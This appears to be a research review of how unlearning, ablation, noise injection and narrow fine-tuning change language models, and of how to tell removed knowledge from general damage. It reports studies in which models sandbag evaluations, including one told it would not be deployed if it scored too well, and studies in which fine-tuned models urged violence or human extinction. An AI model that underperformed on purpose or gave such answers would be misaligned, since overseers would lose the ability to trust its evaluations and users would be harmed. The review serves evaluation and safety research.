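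NPO also keeps moving the model away from its original weights, but more slowly than gradient ascent. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that this distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that passed the 0.05 threshold and kept most of the model's general performance. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent but false sentences. Giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain data preserves ordinary sentence patterns, which brings the model closer to one that never saw the authors.

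Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations instead of probabilities. As Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, define it, the researcher picks a layer and a fixed random vector u, then fine-tunes the model to minimise

‖h_new(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²,

where h stands for the activations at that layer before and after the change, and c and α are settings. Both terms are squared distances, so neither can go below zero. On hazardous text, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the question was. RMU therefore does deliberately, on one topic, what very strong steering does to every prompt. Its specificity depends on whether the damage stays within that topic.

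### What a score of 25% means

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard test for unlearning. WMDP has several thousand four-option questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The scorer takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, so even a broken model gives an answer to every question.

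Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP and 60% on MMLU before unlearning. If it scores 25% on both afterwards, it is doing no better than guessing, and general damage explains the result. If it scores 25% on WMDP and 59% on MMLU, general damage is a poor explanation, because it would probably have lowered the MMLU score too. The second pattern indicates a targeted effect, though the model may still have the knowledge in a form the test doesn't detect.

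Intermediate scores are easier to compare after subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn. If general damage made the model guess on a random share of all questions, it should keep the same fraction of its margin over 25% on both tests. The table applies this comparison to scores that Li, Pan and colleagues report for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are calculated from those scores. MT-Bench tests conversation, and its lowest mark is 1.

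| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench | Margin kept, WMDP biology | Margin kept, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 58.5% | 7.33 | | |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 45.2% | 1.00 | 85% | 60% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 53.7% | 7.09 | 50% | 86% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 41.5% | 5.48 | 75% | 49% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 57.0% | 7.20 | 11% | 96% |

CUT is the predecessor of RMU. It uses the difference between the model's activations for the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the same hazardous subject, where RMU uses a random vector. An April 2024 note from the project's code repository, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes RMU as a simpler method "with similar performance".

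CUT left the model with 11% of its margin over chance on WMDP biology. General damage that severe would have brought MMLU down to about 29%, but it stayed at 57.0%, so CUT's effect was largely targeted. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, and SSD both removed more of the model's general knowledge than of its hazardous knowledge, and after LLMU the model could no longer hold a conversation. On a larger model, Yi-34B, CUT lowered WMDP biology from 76.3% to 30.9%, MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0% and MT-Bench from 7.65 to 7.11.

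The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page summarises these results as a drop to random chance with MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". That is fair for the MMLU average, but Li, Pan and colleagues report that accuracy fell greatly in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material, while college biology and college computer science held up. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a fall of 30 points in two of them would lower an equally weighted average by only about one point.

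This overreach counts against specificity because Li, Pan and colleagues meant to keep introductory virology, but it isn't general degradation. They attribute it to the retain set, which was Wikipedia text from which the model couldn't learn where the hazardous material ended. The same weakness could affect other studies that pair WMDP with an MMLU score, including *Don't Forget It!*, a 2025 paper on unlearning by clamping features inside a model.

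### When the model stops answering

Doshi and Stickland tested LLMU and RMU on Zephyr and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a different scoring method. A model got no credit for a question if it gave no usable answer, so its accuracy could fall far below 25%. They also reported accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Dividing the first accuracy by the second gives the share of questions answered, which allows the same kind of decomposition as for coherence.

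For Zephyr under LLMU, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 66% to 18.5%. But the model answered only about 27% of the questions and got 69% of those right, slightly more than before. The entire fall came from missing answers. Under RMU, Zephyr answered about 37% of the questions and got 39% of those right. Llama under RMU answered about 36% and got 30% of those right, compared with 71% before unlearning. RMU reduced both the number of answers and their accuracy. The questions a damaged model still answers may be the easier ones, which would inflate its accuracy on them.

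Unlearning the WMDP material with LLMU also reduced Llama's general ability. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. The size of these losses partly reflects how Doshi and Stickland chose their models. They looked for a saved version that scored below 20% on the unlearned topic, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, and this one barely met the last two criteria.

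Some models that met the MMLU limit also had badly damaged language. Doshi and Stickland measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on a collection of web pages. Zephyr's rose from 7.9 to about 2 billion after it unlearned general biology with LLMU. A model that rated every token equally likely would score in the tens of thousands. The RMU version that Li, Pan and colleagues released had a perplexity of 8.5, and it was the only one in the study without a noticeable drop on MMLU or MT-Bench.

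### What comes back after retraining

Doshi and Stickland then trained the unlearned models a little more on ordinary web text not selected for biology content. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions at each stage.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
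| Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

Brief training on general web text is unlikely to have taught the models enough biology from scratch to bring them so close to their original scores, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

Doshi and Stickland conclude that the methods teach the model a filter that blocks harmful questions. This conclusion fits RMU well but is less secure for LLMU, because retraining on ordinary text would also repair a model whose grasp of language had broken down. Recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was not removed, but it would be expected with either a filter or general damage. Measurements of general ability from before the retraining are needed to distinguish the two, and for LLMU they suggest that damage played a large part.

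Asking the questions differently also raised scores, though guessing could account for some of the gains. Zephyr under RMU went from 15% to 29% on WMDP biology, but a model that started guessing on every question would reach 25%. Guessing can't explain the rise from 3% to 37% in Llama under LLMU.

The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU as flooding the model's activations with junk when the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. RMU may have erased the rest, or this particular repair may have failed to recover it.

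Li, Pan and colleagues argued that CUT does more than hide knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But CUT works by changing those activations, so the probes could fail even if the weights still held the knowledge, which makes the results after retraining more informative.

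### A perfect score for a broken model

Gradient ascent can achieve the best possible forgetting scores by destroying a model's ability to write coherent text. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (October 2025) used gradient ascent and NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of the TOFU authors. When they asked the gradient ascent model what one author's parents did for a living, it repeated the word "always" over and over. This reply scored 0.00 on three standard measures, where lower scores are supposed to mean better forgetting.

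NPO produced a different failure. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked which language another author wrote in, the original model named English in a full sentence. The NPO model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, text overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, and a measure called truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34. These scores suggested substantial forgetting, but the reply still contained the fact the model was supposed to have lost.

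Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the second failure to the "squeezing effect". The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one reply raises that of others. Much of the lost probability goes to replies that were already likely, often paraphrases of the suppressed one. As a remedy, they also train the model against its most likely alternative replies. To catch both failures, they have an LLM judge rate how natural each reply is and how far it departs from the original answer.

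*BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark that measures forgetting by how much the unlearned model's answers overlap with the original model's. It adds a different fluency check based on how predictable those answers are to the original model. This should expose random words, but one word repeated many times quickly becomes predictable and might pass.

### Knowledge hidden in a working model

Since 2025, studies have increasingly found unlearned models that function well and still hold the knowledge they were meant to lose, so neither damage to the model nor removal of the knowledge explains their low scores when tested on it.

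Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They asked about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event) and indirectly, without naming the event, and counted a fact as retained if any version of the question recovered it. After unlearning with RMU, direct questions recovered 4% of the facts, down from 92%. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and using all the versions raised it to 100%. The model's score on unrelated general knowledge fell only from 86% to 84%.

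Gradient ascent with a retain term did more damage. It reduced the share of facts the model revealed in answer to at least one question from 100% to 16%, but general knowledge fell to 64%. Accuracy also fell from 36% to 6% on questions that had only their form in common with the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds a sprinter took to finish a race. With a retain set that covered neighbouring topics and similar wording, the same method reduced the share of facts revealed to 4%. Average accuracy on everything the model should have kept was then 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning and 23.8% with the earlier retain set. Gradient ascent does tend to cause the breakdown that Zhang and colleagues describe, but here the choice of retain data largely contained it.

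In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) applied NPO and RMU to three models and compared each forgetting metric's scores on the forget set and on related text with different wording. The scores differed noticeably in 61.1% of cases, and the related text usually looked less forgotten. A generally broken model should do badly on both, so this gap is better evidence of narrow suppression than of breakage.

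*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sets an even stricter standard, under which a fact remains if a capable judge can infer it from other things the model knows. A model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. By this standard, common tests overestimate unlearning. But meeting it would require removing some of those related facts too, and the more knowledge is removed on purpose, the harder it is to distinguish the intended loss from collateral damage.

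### Comparing methods at equal retention

Two unlearning methods rarely do the same amount of general damage, so a direct comparison of their forgetting scores can favour whichever one broke the model more. Qizhou Wang and colleagues propose a correction in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), a paper also known as *Unlearning with Control*. They mix the weights of the original and unlearned models, which can be written as

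θ_mixed = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_unlearned.

The mixed model is the unlearned model at α = 1 and the original at α = 0. For each method, α is tuned to bring performance on non-targeted data to a common level, and the mixed models are then compared on how much they have forgotten. Extraction strength measures both performance and forgetting, and is higher when a model needs to see less of a text before it can complete the rest.

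Suppose the original model scores 80 on both the topic to be unlearned and everything else. Method A lowers these scores to 5 and 50, and method B lowers them to 20 and 75. Method A seems to remove more knowledge of the topic. The researcher then mixes some of the original weights back into A's model until its general score is also 75. If its score on the topic has risen to 60, most of A's advantage came from damaging general ability, and B is the better method. If it has risen only to 10, A is better because it removes more knowledge of the topic at the same general score.

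Wang's group reports that model behaviour changes smoothly as α varies, which the procedure requires. Models that match on one measure of general ability can still differ on others. The comparison also ranks methods without showing that any of them removed knowledge, since a precise filter could do very well without removing any. Doshi and Stickland instead brought each method below 20% on the forgotten topic and then compared the models' remaining general ability.

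### Whether gibberish is good enough

A developer who only wants to block dangerous output could reasonably accept gibberish in reply to hazardous prompts. Li, Pan and colleagues had this kind of use in mind, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users see only its output. An automated attack quickly broke the original Yi-34B but drew only gibberish from the model after CUT, and they took this as a sign that the unlearning was robust. Zhang and colleagues also allow that such replies may be tolerable if the aim is only to prevent undesirable content, but consider them unsatisfactory if the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the data.

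Even for the narrower purpose, the model has to produce gibberish whenever someone asks for the hazardous information, and only then. The experiments with reworded and indirect questions show that current methods often fail to produce it when they should. Peleg and colleagues also found gibberish in answers to unrelated questions. When they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

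Peleg and colleagues also object that methods which only suppress an answer give the developer no control over what replaces it. Some of their unlearned models answered a question about a real singer with invented scandals. The researchers call such output ethically and legally unacceptable, and their own method trains the model to decline instead. That is a good argument for refusal in a public product, although a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge.

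The case for accepting gibberish output is weakest when users can retrain the model. Li, Pan and colleagues present unlearning as a defence against malicious fine-tuning through a developer's interface, but they concede that CUT doesn't prevent relearning when the weights are public. If harmless web text is enough to restore most of the lost accuracy, the defence looks doubtful in both settings.

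A claim that unlearning removed knowledge needs evidence about the weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) obtained such evidence by deciding in advance where a model would store certain facts. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people could change only the 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. They could then check whether unlearning changed the right weights. Leading methods did well when judged by the models' output but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient-based method applied to the correct weights erased the details and resisted recovery much better. Removal therefore seems possible, at least in this artificial setting where the researchers know which weights to change.

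## Ablation and noise: what removing a part does to the rest

Outside artificial settings like LACUNA's, researchers have to find out which parts of a model a behaviour depends on, and they usually do this by ablation. The later layers still need some input, so the researcher has to substitute something for the removed part's output. A badly chosen substitute can do more harm than the loss of the part.

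### What goes in place of the missing part

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common substitutes. Let A(x) be the output of some part of the model on prompt x. The part could be a whole layer, a single direction, or an attention head, which is a small unit that moves information between positions in the text. The last column of the table uses an invented example in which A(x) is 4 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half.

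| Kind of ablation | What replaces A(x) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of A over many prompts | 7 |
| Resample | the value of A on another prompt, picked at random | 4 or 10 |
| Optimal | the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones | found by search |

None of these four substitutes depends on the current prompt, so each removes all the information the part contributed about that prompt. Subtracting an activation's component along a direction, as Arditi's group did with refusal, is zero ablation of a single coordinate.

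In the example, the later layers received only a 4 or a 10 during training, so nothing in training determined how they would respond to a 0 or a 7. Even if the model predicts equally well with a 4 or a 10, so that the part carries nothing relevant, replacing its output with 0 could push later activations outside their normal range and ruin the prediction.

A resampled value is realistic on its own but may contradict the rest of the prompt. Li and Janson use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". If an attention head's output comes from a sentence about two other people, the later layers receive conflicting information about who is in the story.

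### How much of the measured loss is misleading input

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading input "spoofing". Because all four substitutes delete the same information, any difference between the losses they cause must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation gives the smallest loss possible. A random substitute can't do better, because its loss is an average over the values it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term. If zero ablation causes a loss Δ and optimal ablation causes a loss Δ_opt, at least Δ − Δ_opt of the loss from zero ablation is due to spoofing.

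They measured these losses in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, ablating one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. Misleading input therefore accounted for at least 89%, 67% and 82% of the measured loss respectively. The true shares could be higher because even the best constant may give the later layers slightly misleading input.

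GPT-2 small is an old, tiny model, and this is one artificial task, so the shares could be very different for refusal or deception in a current model. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the size of an ablation effect as a measure of how much the part contributed before it was removed.

The choice of substitute can also change how good an explanation seems. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections GPT-2 small uses for this task. Under the other kinds of ablation, an automated search found smaller sets of connections with 84–85% less loss than the manual set. Under optimal ablation, the best set of the same size had only 29% less loss.

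Optimal ablation can hide the role of a component that matters for safety. Suppose a component sends a "refuse" signal on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones, and a researcher tests it only on harmful prompts. The constant that best preserves the model's behaviour is then the "refuse" signal itself, so the ablated model keeps refusing and the component appears to do nothing. Mean ablation fails in the same way if the average comes only from harmful prompts. Including harmless prompts largely solves the problem, because no single constant then preserves the model's behaviour on both kinds of prompt.

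### When later layers make up the loss

Ablation can also understate what a part does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers run on the changed input.

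For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more than it had before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less.

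In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 points would lower the final score by only about 0.6, so a researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the layer's direct contribution by a factor of more than three. Earlier work suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

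If ablating a component leaves deception unchanged, the component may still help produce deception in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues studied only factual recall, in one model and at the level of whole layers, so we don't know how far safety behaviours recover in this way. Compensation makes a part look less important, while spoofing makes it look more important. Both can happen in the same experiment, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

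### Clamping features to unlearn biology

Some researchers ablate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature adds its own direction to the activation, and many correspond to a recognisable topic. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used such features to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The study tested only the WMDP questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which almost rules out lucky guesses. For Gemma 2B, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

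One feature in Gemma 2B responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and on a sample question the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. Farrell and colleagues then clamped the feature, setting it to a fixed negative value whenever it became active. At around −20, the model gave one of the wrong answers a probability above 99%.

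Setting the feature to −20 on the words that activate it strongly steers the model away from the feature, which is very different from removing it. The feature's natural values are never negative and peak at about 11. The result also does not look like ignorance, because a model that had simply lost the fact should be unsure which option was right. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge from replacing it with something false, and their method leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

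Clamping this single feature had few side effects, and clamped values down to −30 did not reduce accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. But unlearning more of the biology questions required clamping many features at once. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 50 features could lower the biology score about as far as RMU, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, but it reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions more. On ordinary web text, it seemed to raise the model's prediction error less than RMU did. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the side effects were similar to RMU's or larger. RMU also biased Gemma 2B toward option A, which the model chose on 62% of questions afterwards, up from 25%.

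Their most informative experiment tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They used the same biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. On Gemma 2 2B this produced much less unlearning and higher overall prediction error, so the original result depended on the biology directions. On Gemma 2B the random directions produced just as much unlearning. In that model, almost any large push seems to lower the score if it is applied when biology comes up. A benchmark on other subjects would miss this non-specific effect because the disruption occurs mainly on biology text.

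*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* is more favourable to the technique. But both Gemma models lost accuracy on the biology questions under clamping, and the difference between them showed only in the comparison with random directions. A good unlearning score on another model would leave the same doubt about whether clamping had removed specific knowledge or degraded the model generally.

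### Random parts as a baseline

Removing enough of any model will break it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a 2026 study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating attention layers took the refusal score to zero, but when the experimenters read the replies, they found gibberish. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes ablating attention heads that appear to suppress refusal in reasoning models. Removing 10% of these heads more than doubled a refusal score, but the experimenters tested actual replies only at 1% and 3%, because removing many heads could cause "generation collapse". The result at 10% may therefore come from a model that can no longer write properly.

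The natural matched control for ablation is to ablate an equal number of random parts. If zeroing 30 random heads lowers the refusal rate as much as zeroing 30 chosen ones, the experiment gives no reason to think the chosen heads have a special role. The control needs several random sets to show how much the result varies, since one set might happen to include an important head.

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared targeted and random ablation to study how models refuse. They propose that some attention heads detect harmful words, certain neurons pass the signal on, and later "refusal heads" turn it into a refusal. To test this, they zeroed up to 5% of attention heads or 3% of neurons, starting with those that scored highest for the proposed role. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers chosen at random from the rest of the network, leaving the refusal heads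 in place, and averaged the results over 10 draws. They report that removing the detection heads weakened the signal from the refusal heads, and that removing the chosen neurons weakened it more.

Zeroing the same number of random neurons is an imperfect control. Chu and colleagues chose neurons by how much they add along a refusal direction, which favours neurons with large outputs. A random neuron usually has a smaller output, so zeroing it disturbs the model less. A closer match would use random neurons from the same layers with outputs of similar size. The experiment also measured an internal signal, so it does not establish how much actual refusals changed.

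Chu and colleagues also amplified all three groups of components. Under one type of attack, the average share of safe responses across six models rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7%. Their automated judge counted every reply as safe unless it classified it as harmful, so the safe replies could include gibberish. The small loss of accuracy makes widespread breakdown unlikely, although an average over six models could hide serious damage to one of them.

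Comparisons with random ablations don't always give clear results. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety reasons. Ablating heads linked specifically to knowledge-based refusals reduced the corresponding internal signal more than ablating random heads did "in most cases". In a version of Gemma, ablating these heads also raised the signal on prompts that called for a safety refusal. The paper treats the experiment as evidence about the measured signal, not as a complete account of how the model refuses.

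### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Random damage should lower a model's scores, so damage is an unlikely explanation when a score rises. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used this idea to test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. They added random noise to a model's weights in small steps and tested the model after each one. If the noise disrupts whatever is holding the score down before it disrupts the ability, the score rises before it falls. Their improvement ratio is the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

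The experiments covered three kinds of sandbagging. Some models were told to answer incorrectly, and others were fine-tuned to do well only when the prompt contained a password. In the third kind, Mistral Large read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. In all 17 model-benchmark pairings that used instructions, noise improved the model's performance significantly more when it was told to sandbag than when it had normal instructions. Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 mathematics problems without noise, and two noisy versions solved all 30.

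On multiple-choice tests, damage can explain some of these gains. Phi-3-medium's improvement ratio on a set of school science questions was 10.3. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, far under the 25% expected from guessing. Noise that reduced it to guessing would have more than doubled its score. A rise is evidence against damage only if the final score is above chance. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because guessing rarely produces the right number. A password-locked DeepSeek model improved fivefold on such problems under noise, but did not improve when it had the password.

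Later results were much less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. After the exercise, the researchers added noise to two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably. For models that were only instructed to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

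A ratio can be small even when noise recovers the hidden ability. Cedar scored 75% on one reasoning benchmark while sandbagging and 90% with its password, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. Its ratio reached about 1.25. But scores also rose with noise when the models had their passwords and were not sandbagging. Some of this rise is probably luck, because the ratio uses the best score from many noisy runs and tends to exceed 1 even if noise has no real benefit.

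Taylor and colleagues also found that the ratio was higher the further a model had fallen below the original Llama model they trained it from (a correlation of 0.74). The trend was similar with and without the password. Noise also improved Oak on two benchmarks where its makers had not intended it to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method detects underperformance whether or not it is deliberate. A rise above chance is therefore good evidence that a model had more ability than it was showing, but weak evidence that it was holding back on purpose.

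If noise brings no improvement, the model may still be sandbagging. Tice and colleagues point out that the test works only if noise disrupts the sandbagging more than the ability, and they expect performance on difficult tasks to be more fragile. A model that recognised the noise might also keep underperforming on purpose. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) concerns noise in activations, whereas this test adds noise to the weights.

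## Narrow fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model something specific and may also damage it. This makes the cause of a change in behaviour harder to identify than with random noise, which damages a model without teaching it anything. The problem recurs throughout the research on emergent misalignment.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and never mentioned them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers suggested violence to get cash, told users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity.

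In the main test, the model answers each of eight open-ended questions many times. An LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that later studies have tried many new kinds of training data but mostly kept this scoring method.

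### Forgetting as the rival explanation

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit new data, and the usual training objective does nothing to preserve what the weights already encoded. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, regard emergent misalignment as an example. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that alignment depends on a fairly small set of internal structures that many tasks share, and that narrow training can weaken or overwrite them. If so, the model can sometimes produce harmful text because it has lost some of its earlier training, without having acquired a harmful disposition.

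The loss could be general degradation, where the model becomes confused and some of its answers happen to read as harmful. It could also be guardrail erosion, which takes very little training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five training steps.

Loss of refusal alone does not explain the original result well. Most of the eight questions are harmless, so a model that had merely stopped refusing could still answer them sensibly. For forgetting to explain the result, training must also have eroded the model's tendency to give decent answers to ordinary questions.

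### What the control datasets show

Betley's group trained control models on two other datasets. The "secure" dataset paired coding requests with sound answers. The "educational-insecure" dataset kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

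The educational control is more informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code. If learning to produce that code were enough to cause misalignment, the educational models should have become misaligned too. But they may have stayed aligned partly because training changed their weights less. A request for vulnerable code makes vulnerable code a likely answer, and training on text that is already likely under the model changes it less. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, where misalignment rose as the training text became less predictable to the model.

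The secure control has a different weakness, which is that its prompts may not match those in the insecure dataset. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, describe the prompts as the same, but Domingues and colleagues report that the two datasets share less than 5% of them. If that is right, the datasets differ in what users asked for as well as in the quality of the code.

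Later work has better controls. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote both correct and incorrect answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not after training on the correct ones. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

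Domingues and colleagues did this on a larger scale with EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these they also trained on the same prompts with good answers. They measure each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

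Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% therefore scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 after training on the harmful datasets and −0.023 after training on the controls, so the control models became very slightly better behaved.

In one control, Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues accept that, for this model, part of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from fine-tuning on code in general.

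### Models with no refusals to lose

Wang and colleagues tested the erosion account more directly by repeating their experiment on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Loss of refusal training cannot explain this result, since the model had none to lose. However, it had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning might have eroded the effects of that training.

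The content of the training data also affects the kind of misalignment that appears. According to Domingues and colleagues' summary of Wang's results, models trained on insecure code tend to give answers about seizing control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations. A uniform loss of ability would not readily produce this difference.

Dubiński and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence against general degradation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched the original model's. General degradation should not depend on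 whether the user mentions fishing. Guardrail erosion is harder to exclude, because training might erode safe behaviour only in the contexts it covers.

The same group found a weakness in the educational control. They put the standard questions inside wording that resembled the educational requests, including a note that the task was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). So training on insecure code can cause misalignment even when the request gives a legitimate reason for the code, at least in one model. This doesn't support general degradation either, because a generally degraded model should also give bad answers without the special wording.

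In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to produce more coherent examples of emergent misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, they showed the effect across model families and sizes, and also when training only rank-one adapters. These adapters are the smallest version of a common method that trains a few extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect evidently doesn't require changing much of the model, but a small change can still do wide damage, so this result is at most suggestive evidence against general degradation.

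Wang and colleagues also found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The examples could have switched off a harmful persona or repaired a shallow loss of safety training. The recovery of unlearned knowledge after retraining also has more than one possible explanation.

### Signs of damage in the fine-tuned models

Some fine-tuned models show signs of damage. The standard judge prompt has a separate label for answers that consist of unrelated Python code, which the models sometimes produce. Wang and colleagues suspect that these answers are one reason training on insecure code produced lower misalignment scores than training on bad advice. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025), a study of open-weight models, found that measured misalignment rates depend heavily on the format of the response.

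In the EMERGE experiments, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models. Averaged over the 13 datasets, it fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 23.0 in Ministral-3-14B, but by only 0.9 in Gemma-4-31B. Ministral also had the largest shift towards misalignment (0.565) and lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that damage may explain part of its shift. But the pattern doesn't hold across models. Although Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence, it shifted by only 0.236, and its ability scores did not fall.

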